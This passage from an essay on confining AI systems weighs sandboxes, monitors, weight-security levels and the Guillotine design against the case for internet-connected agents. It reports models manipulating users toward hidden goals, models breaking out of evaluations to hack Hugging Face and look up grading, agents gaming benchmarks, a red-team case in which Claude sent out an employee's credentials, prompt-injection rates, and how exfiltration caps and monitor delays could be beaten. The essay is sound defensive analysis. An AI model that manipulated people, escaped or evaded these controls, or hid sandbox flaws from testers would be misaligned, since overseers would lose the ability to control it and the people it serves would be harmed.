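Experiments with real models have published methods and much larger samples, although they test easier things than opening a box.

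For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. A random draw decided for each question whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

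| Persuader was pushing | Quiz takers went along with Claude | Quiz takers went along with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer (overall) | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

People also get questions wrong by themselves, so Claude did not cause all of those wrong answers. The ten-point gap between Claude and the paid human persuaders is more informative, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues link this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. The fading is only partly reassuring, because a confined superintelligence could give correct answers for years and then mislead people once.

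In *LLM Wardens* (May 2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues asked 120 people to make four decisions each after talking with an AI assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker of two candidates or to buy a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time. In one scenario, which is fairly close to a gatekeeper's job, a coding assistant helping to set up a website tried to get permission to read and change the files in the user's home directory.

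Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned the user about signs of manipulation but could not block anything. With a warden present, the hidden goal succeeded 30.4% of the time. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario and by 19 in the hiring scenario, where the drop was not statistically significant. The wardens also raised false alarms, and honest assistants succeeded 8.6 percentage points less often.

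Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of simulated conversations in which models also played the users. Without a warden, the manipulator achieved its hidden goal in 34.7% of conversations. The weakest wardens, no more capable than the simulated users they protected, reduced that to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. A guard apparently doesn't have to match the system it watches. But the models in this experiment were all on sale at about the same time, and the gap in capability between a superintelligence and its guard might be much wider.

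Changing the AI that does the persuading can also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could talk people into believing conspiracy theories, and that later corrections could reverse the effect. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. These protections are useful for a chatbot that follows its instructions, but they are little help with a confined AI whose goals nobody can verify, because it might ignore the instruction. A correction would also come too late if the mistaken belief had already led somebody to let the AI out.

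Together, the experiments suggest that human judgment isn't a reliable barrier, even against models far short of superintelligence. They don't measure how a trained gatekeeper would do, because none of the participants had resolved in advance to refuse and they had little to lose. The wardens' success suggests that an institution should never leave the decision to one person talking alone with the system, the arrangement the AI-box rules require.

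### Building nothing, or confining only weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the case against isolation that nobody should build a superintelligence until people know how to give it good goals, which they think is possible in principle. They think isolation cannot substitute for that knowledge. They also predicted that developers would not seriously try to isolate their systems, because connected systems make more money.

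OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to take its training off the live web counts against the unqualified version of that prediction, but only weakly. The rule covers training, and OpenAI still sells products that use the internet.

The best reply to "do not build it" comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of competition. They say that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, control of the future would go to a more reckless developer's AI. The same would happen if the company built nothing. "Do not build it" is therefore weak advice for a single developer, because following it might only change who builds the machine. It works better as an argument for stopping everyone through an international ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares do want, but it is then only as practical as the ban.

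Turchin would instead use confinement only for systems below superintelligence, partly to prevent them from reaching it. His model is the nuclear power plant, where engineers keep the chain reaction steady and shut it down at the first sign of growth, rather than trying to contain an unlimited one. He proposes four levels of defence for AI: a safe design, monitoring to detect the moment the system turns against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures in case it gets out. He gives isolation alone about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

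The plan depends on having many defences. Turchin calculates that if there are 30 of them, and each fails 90% of the time, all of them will fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). This is correct if the failures are independent, but that is a strong assumption when one intelligent system is working against all the defences at once. If the 30 defences amounted to only five independent ones, they would all fail together 59% of the time.

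Turchin would also limit how many questions people ask an oracle. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% after 1,000 questions, 37% after 10,000 and close to zero after 100,000. Such a limit might suit a research project with a short list of problems, but not a commercial product. Turchin accepts that any containment would eventually break if millions of AI systems ran for many years.

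Turchin puts the safe level at around "10 human", meaning a system about as capable as ten people working together, which he calls an intuitive bet. He expects a system above the level of 1,000 humans to break most of the defences. He acknowledges that a full containment system might cost billions of dollars and soon be obsolete, and he shares the WebGPT defenders' worry that owners would trust the containment too much.

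Turchin's conclusion is more useful than a general verdict on confinement, because developers can use it to decide what to do with a system that already exists. The most serious objection is that nobody can tell when a system has crossed Turchin's limit. A developer who adopted it would need a test that showed when a system was approaching it, and nobody yet knows how to measure an AI's ability in numbers of humans. AI abilities are uneven, so a model might do the work of ten people at one task and a thousand at another. Developers can also run many copies of a model, and a hundred systems at the "10 human" level, if they worked together, might amount to one at the level that Turchin considers unsafe. Confinement may also fail below the limit, since the models that reached outside systems in the tests of 2026 were not superintelligent.

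## The case for limited access behind several layers of security

Turchin proposes using many defences at once to confine AI systems, but only those below a certain level of ability. Security engineers at AI companies already work in roughly this way, though without a fixed limit on ability. They give a model the access its task requires if they could tolerate the worst it might do with it, and they try not to depend on any one barrier.

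Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account by the company's engineers, explains that the risk from an agent depends on how often it does something harmful and how much damage it can do when that happens. Better training and safeguards have made harmful actions rarer, the engineers say, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and permissions. A year earlier, they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services. That access is now routine because agents do work that used to take a person or a whole team, and withholding it would mean losing much of that benefit. Since the engineers can't be certain what an agent will try to do, they concentrate on limiting the damage by restricting what it can reach.

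Limited access behind several layers of security works for a model whose worst likely action would be bad but repairable. It doesn't justify connecting a model that might do something irreversible, and the engineers don't claim it does. They judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release in April 2026, and they expect to release similar models more widely once other organisations have strengthened their critical systems. So the right amount of access also depends on other organisations' defences.

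A company could instead ask a person to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could change files in one folder without asking and had no network access by default. This barrier reduced the number of requests by 84%, which let the agent work more freely and left people with fewer decisions to get wrong.

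As with Turchin's 30 defences, extra barriers help much less if they tend to fail together. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), uses a strict test of independence. The security team must believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had completely failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer gives way, the whole system fails the test.

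Few companies seem to have met that standard by the summer of 2026. Anthropic admitted in August that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer, the correct configuration of the test environment.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

A container is the cheapest common barrier. It gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program still shares the host computer's kernel, the central part of the operating system. Containers start quickly, so a company can run thousands of them, but a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. For this reason, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a post by a specialist in the technology, says that "containers don't contain".

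Anthropic's chat product runs Claude's code in a container reinforced with gVisor, software that handles many of the program's requests itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. Each container lasts for one session. Claude can't reach the user's own files from there and has no lasting workspace, which limits the jobs it can do.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. A program that took over that kernel would need another flaw, in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), to get out. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Many Cowork users can't read the commands an agent runs, so they can't usefully approve them. Inside the virtual machine, Claude can see the folder the user selected but almost nothing else on the computer.

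Virtual machines are slower to start and can fail. Whenever Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept only the part that runs code inside. Corporate customers also complained that their own security software couldn't see into the virtual machine. They can collect logs afterwards, but that is no substitute for watching live, so stronger isolation can weaken the monitoring that is supposed to back it up.

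Separate hardware avoids sharing a kernel or processor. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends keeping a model's weights on machines that do nothing else and have only a few defined connections to the outside. This is the most expensive option, since nobody can use the spare capacity for other work, and RAND suspected that ordinary cloud services could not provide it.

Anthropic's engineers found that the well-established tools held up and the parts they had written themselves failed. Their advice to be wary of custom components is sensible, but a component from an established supplier can fail too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the weak point in July was an outside company's package service that OpenAI's sandboxes could reach and that had its own internet connection. Any shared service of this kind is effectively part of the sandbox's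 boundary, and engineers need to defend it as such.

OpenAI has since reorganised its research systems with this in mind. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes and for software that a model's output might compromise. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with standing privileges. It designed the new network controls so that breaking one workload, or one service that supports it, would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The strictest rules apply to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability.

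### Outbound traffic, allowlists and credentials

Many networks allow any outbound connection unless somebody has forbidden it. When a network blocks outbound traffic by default, a connection fails unless somebody has approved it. In an effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to work this way. A forgotten setting then usually leaves a connection closed instead of open, but engineers have to find every connection that legitimate work needs, and work stops wherever they miss one.

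The approved connections make up the allowlist, and Anthropic learned that data can still leak through an approved address. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Someone outside the company reported that a user's documents could be sent through that address to a stranger's account. The filter allowed this traffic, as designed, because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the current user's session.

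Anthropic's engineers now treat an allowlist entry as permission to use every function the address offers, and those functions can change after the address is approved. They apply the same thinking to tools, and would use an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can also alter it.

Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that prove who is making a request, should be kept outside the sandbox so that nothing inside can leak them. Often, a program outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it to requests it has approved. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host computer and gives the virtual machine a temporary pass with fewer powers, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's account. An agent can still misuse a service it has permission to use, but it can't take the key and use it elsewhere.

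An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why these measures matter even when a model has no bad intentions. A researcher on a test team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's training did little to prevent this because the request came from its legitimate user, and the engineers point out that a human contractor would probably have done the same. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the transfer, as would running Claude in a sandbox without access to the credentials file.

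The test was small and used one set of instructions, so 24 out of 25 is weak evidence of how often such tricks work in general. It does show that a barrier which depends on the model's judgment can fail almost every time in a case its designers didn't foresee, whereas barriers in the network don't depend on that judgment.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

The measures above matter most during cyber evaluations, when the model's usual safeguards are off. These tests reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually appear. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it follows too.

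By default, the evaluation must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model, which runs on Anthropic's computers, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers must check this arrangement before every evaluation. The July incidents happened because a connection that everyone believed closed was open. Checking takes little effort and can catch this kind of mistake. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

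Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test starts. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally the whole exercise takes place inside a second sandbox. The result is only as reliable as the model's effort, and a model could leave a weakness out of its report so that it could escape later.

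Another rule is to confirm that the task has a solution. Agents that face an impossible task, or a target that has gone offline, tend to try other approaches, some of which take them outside the test. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident and now trains models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

The prompt has to instruct the model not to go beyond specified limits on targets, actions and parts of the network. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a flaw in the sandbox leaves the internet reachable. A model that has been told it has no access and then finds a working connection has reason to think that the connection is part of a simulation and that nothing it does there is real. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the July incidents.

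Such instructions take almost no effort to add, and there is some evidence that this kind of layer helps. When OpenAI re-ran the type of evaluation behind its July incident, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. Instructions also do nothing to restrain a model that ignores them.

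The last requirement is a monitor that watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout the run. The monitor has a description of what the model is allowed to do, and it alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond that. Some evaluations need the internet, and for these Anthropic will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted area.

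The rules are reasonable but narrow. They apply to organisations that run cyber evaluations in their own environments, and in August Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. The rules also came late. Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had paused most new product features. By its own account, it had still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

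### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

Unlike the other layers, monitoring makes it possible to respond to something nobody predicted. It also makes the other layers more effective, because an agent that might eventually open a locked door after 10,000 unnoticed attempts probably won't open it if the third attempt sets off an alarm.

Before July 2026, both companies had monitors but did not use them everywhere. OpenAI ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that went wrong. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, though it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI tested the system on events it had already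 studied in detail.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Detectors that use little compute check everything and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the whole sequence of actions.

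The rules include two separate periods of 30 minutes:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up something worrying.
2. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

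The best feature of this rule is that researchers need proof that a run is safe before they can continue it, so they cannot go ahead when people are unsure. Researchers have strong reasons to let an expensive run continue, and a weaker rule would let them do so until somebody proved that it was dangerous.

The system's weakness is that it acts slowly. If both periods run their full length, an agent can carry on for an hour after the system first detects it, and the agent may have been active for some time before that. A person still has to press the button. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations is already closer to that. When it detects an escape attempt or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

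Automatic blocking is faster, but it also interrupts harmless work. The automatic approval system in Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps what the user wanted. Developers can make a monitor stricter so that it catches more, but it will also raise more false alarms. A monitor that misses 17% of the actions it should catch is useful as one of several layers of security, but would be terrible as the only one.

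If a model's score drops during training whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, training may reward hiding the misbehaviour as well as stopping it. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for reinforcement learning to avoid this.

OpenAI estimates that all of this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its systems, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent.

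### Protecting the weights

Because a developer can't switch off a copy that has left its systems, the weights get protection of their own.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who has access |
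| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted weights, stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, so that staff can't easily copy them; two independent layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outbound data, four independent layers |
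| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for serving customers; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outside estimate, not the result of an audit.

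RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. A model that tries to copy itself out is a different kind of attacker because it is already inside. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat such a model as a special form of insider. They expect most defences against state attackers to help against it too, but their first draft, from March 2026, contains no measures specifically for this threat.

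One defence works in much the same way against both. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, while most of what a model legitimately sends out is text, which takes up little space. A cap on outbound data can therefore let the text through and make copying the weights very slow. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. For a file of one terabyte (a million megabytes):

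1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

At the slower speed, a security team has more than a week to notice. At the faster one, the whole file could leave overnight.

However, a thief may not need to copy the whole file. Each weight is a number, and a thief could copy a less precise version of each one and still have a model that works fairly well. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would need at most a tenth of the file's actual size, and preferably to assume less. As an example for SL4, it also suggests that all the connections from a protected facility should together carry no more than 5% of the size of the weights in a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model.

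| Amount to copy | At 100 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 5% of a terabyte a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 20 years |
| 100 gigabytes (a tenth) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2 years |

These figures also show that a cap and a monitor depend on each other. OpenAI's two 30-minute periods add up to an hour, in which a connection of 100 megabytes a second carries 360 gigabytes. That is more than three times the smaller amount in the table, so the pause would come too late. At one megabyte a second, the connection would carry only 3.6 gigabytes in that hour, and the team would still have time to act.

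Anthropic introduced caps on outbound traffic in May 2025, along with more than 100 other security controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the caps preliminary. Unusually heavy traffic can trigger a block, and the company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even someone who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. Setting the caps also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which was an unplanned benefit.

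RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right, because the effect of a cap depends on how the model is used. A small monthly allowance might be enough for researchers studying a model, but not for a popular chatbot. Fifty gigabytes a year is only about eight billion words of plain text, or 80 words a year for each of 100 million users. The company could compress the text or open more facilities, but each new facility would hold another copy of the weights to steal.

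Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in "enclaves" inside a larger air-gapped network. Hardware would cap how much data could leave each enclave, so the limit would hold even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. Staff would carry anything larger than the cap between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. One drawback, according to the draft, is that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. To save capacity, an enclave could remove a model's long intermediate reasoning and send out only the final answer. The task force behind the standard wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

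Even a very strict cap does not stop short messages or commands. A stolen password takes up a few dozen bytes, and an instruction to delete a database might fit on one line. RAND's tightest example, 400 kilobytes an hour, still allows more than 60,000 words an hour, about the length of a short novel. Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are also small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away certain research methods.

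A cap therefore protects against a model's weights leaving, but does very little about what the model does to other people's systems while its weights stay in place. The incidents of 2026 were mainly of the second kind. Only controls on where traffic may go, and what it may do there, address them directly.

### Guillotine

Most of these measures adapt tools built for ordinary software. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) asks what a computer would look like if its designers assumed from the start that the AI inside it was hostile.

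On an ordinary machine, a hypervisor and the programs it controls often take turns on the same processor. Each leaves traces there, such as which data the processor has recently fetched, and a program might use these traces to learn about the hypervisor, through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, but inside a chip. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores with separate memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read and change its memory, or turn it off, but the model's cores have no physical connection through which to do the same to the hypervisor. The hardware also prevents the model from creating new program code while it runs.

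Everything that enters or leaves has to pass through the hypervisor. To use the network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor inspects the request and, if it looks reasonable, carries it out and returns the result. This gives very thorough control, but modern models do most of their calculation on graphics processors, so the checks might slow them down considerably. The paper gives no measurements to show whether they would.

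The hypervisor can place a model at any of six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model works normally, through the channels that the hypervisor controls.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts what goes in and out, or records more of it.
3. **Severed:** the model loses all its channels but stays on, so that people can examine it.
4. **Offline:** the power goes off and a mechanism disconnects the cables.
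5. **Decapitation:** the mechanism damages the cables, and someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the whole installation.

Seven administrators share control of the system. Any three can tighten the model's isolation, but loosening it takes five. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but cannot loosen it. If the control terminal and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline. This is much better than relying on a lone gatekeeper, as in the AI-box games, because three administrators who refuse to be persuaded can both prevent a release and shut the model down. But if the model won over five administrators, the remaining two would be too few to do either.

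The largest gap in the design is the detector, which decides when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues mention several possible methods but leave it to others to supply one. Without a good detector, the hypervisor would inspect every request but still approve a harmful one that looked reasonable. The design also covers only models that have finished training, which excludes reinforcement learning, where developers have recently had to tighten their own rules. The researchers want regulators to require machines built to this design for the riskiest models, and accept that this would make those models more expensive to run.

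Guillotine was only a proposal in 2025, but some of its components already exist. Apple's devices use a similar method to stop programs from changing the core of the operating system, and researchers have mathematically proved that small kernels such as seL4 are free of certain kinds of error. AI chips are further behind. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chipmakers did not plan for physical attacks. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, another newsletter article, the SL5 task force has been building prototypes, and Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure computing clusters.

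The closest a company could come to this now may be a simpler design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. It divides a data centre into strictly separated parts, joined by links that can physically carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says it can be built with proven technology. But the software inside is fixed, few people may enter and connections to the outside are limited, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be of little use to a company whose customers expect an agent to search the web and book flights.

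## The case for connecting AI to the internet

Most people who want AI connected to the internet accept that doing so is risky. They think the benefits are large and that developers can fix most faults as they appear. Many also doubt that anyone will soon build a machine that people could not control, and some add that isolating AI is futile because competitors will not isolate theirs.

### How far access has gone

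Consumer AI products went from reading the web to acting on it in less than four years. Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browsing mode the same year. Both mostly fetched and summarised web pages. By February 2026, Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 443* how parts of the internet were filling up with agents that ran social media accounts and talked to one another.

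The personal agents released that autumn have something close to full access. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week. About a quarter of the people who set Muse up use it daily, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). Many connect it to their email or calendar, and among active users who shop through it, more than a quarter spend over $200 per purchase on average.

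OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, at the end of September for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended Dots to its $20 plan on 2 December. A Dot can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Users in the US approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

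### What a connection is good for

Many useful tasks are impossible without live internet access. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, watching several websites for a suitable apartment, and requesting a refund when a shop cuts the price of a television the user has just bought. A month-old copy of the web would be little help with these. Anthropic's engineers similarly consider programming agents of limited use without access to files, commands and the network.

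This is a strong argument for connecting finished products to the internet, but it barely applies to models in training, which have no customers. OpenAI could therefore take its training off the live web in October and offer Dots to more people in December without contradicting itself.

A connection also lets strangers reach the agent. A web page or an email can contain instructions that the agent follows as if its user had written them, an attack called prompt injection. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt between them. At the single-attempt rate, a malicious email that reached a million such agents would work on about a thousand of them. This is a serious risk, but it is closer to card fraud than to an AI escaping, because people can usually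 repair the damage.

Connecting AI to the internet also allows more realistic testing. According to 机器之心's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, the headline score for leading models was only 33% on ClawBench, a test of everyday tasks on real websites. Developers who tested only on tidy imitations of websites might have missed this weakness. In May, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, for more "open-world evaluations", in which an agent works on a long, real task, usually just once, and people examine closely what it did. They think such tests can reveal things that benchmarks can't, if the testers publish enough detail for others to check.

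Live internet access can also ruin a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. When the researchers used a language model to inspect the logs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was graded. So realism is a good reason to connect an ordinary agent when testing whether it can book a flight, but a much weaker one in a cyber evaluation, where the model is at its most dangerous and has the most to gain from looking up the answers.

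Defenders of computer systems need capable AI too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that this need was the strongest argument he could see for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He said that securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents in real time will require powerful AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

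During the July attack, Hugging Face could not defend itself with the leading American models because the US government had made their developers limit the models' cyber abilities, so the company used Chinese models instead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led more than 40 companies and other organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools.

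This is good evidence against weakening defenders' tools, but the American limits concerned what the models would do, not whether they were online. A defensive agent does have to monitor the live network it protects, but an allowlist can provide that access, and the agent seldom needs the whole web.

### Finding faults while they are cheap

Hilton defended WebGPT in 2022 partly because early web access would reveal problems while little was at stake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the July attack, which it compares to the Morris worm. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant to measure the size of the network. A bug made it keep copying itself until about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, had stopped working. Within weeks the US had its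 first computer emergency response team, CERT.

On this view, people should expect accidents with AI agents, and even welcome them while they do little damage and are easy to understand. Defenders learn from each one where they are weak before somebody attacks on purpose. Governments should therefore build up their ability to respond and avoid banning whole categories of experiment.

The comparison is a good one, but it also shows how slowly institutions learn. CERT began with four part-time workers, and response teams around the world needed more than a decade to learn to work together. According to the essay, there is less time now. Its phrase "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents in complex systems are practically inevitable. He concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

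Nobody can choose the size of an accident in advance, either. Morris did not expect to stop 6,000 machines. A developer can improve the odds by releasing a product in stages, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the limited release of Dots would help the company learn how people used it. (He also said that Dots needed a lot of computing power.)

Wide use of AI is supposed to reveal its faults, which people can correct only if they can see them. According to Сизов, Meta plans a version of Muse that will stop even Meta from viewing what users do with it. That would be good for privacy, but it would also hide some of those faults.

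### People who doubt that superintelligence is coming

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, thinks fears of losing control of AI are mistaken. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he argued while he was Meta's AI chief that people confuse intelligence with dominance, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. At the VivaTech technology fair in June 2026, he said language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and described people who believe otherwise as "LLM-pilled". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he still considers the models useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

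Neither argument is a strong one against isolation. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, which requires no drive to dominate anyone. A model also doesn't need human-level ability at everything to break into a computer; superhuman ability at some kinds of coding may be enough. The CFA Institute quotes LeCun as saying that today's agents cannot predict the consequences of their actions before they act, which he called "a very bad way of designing systems". If he is right, that is a reason to limit what they can access.

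Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the most detailed alternative to the idea of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and organisations stayed in control. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

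For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one barrier around the technology. In the newsletter, they point out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If so, one company's sandbox cannot protect everyone else for long, and others need to strengthen their own systems.

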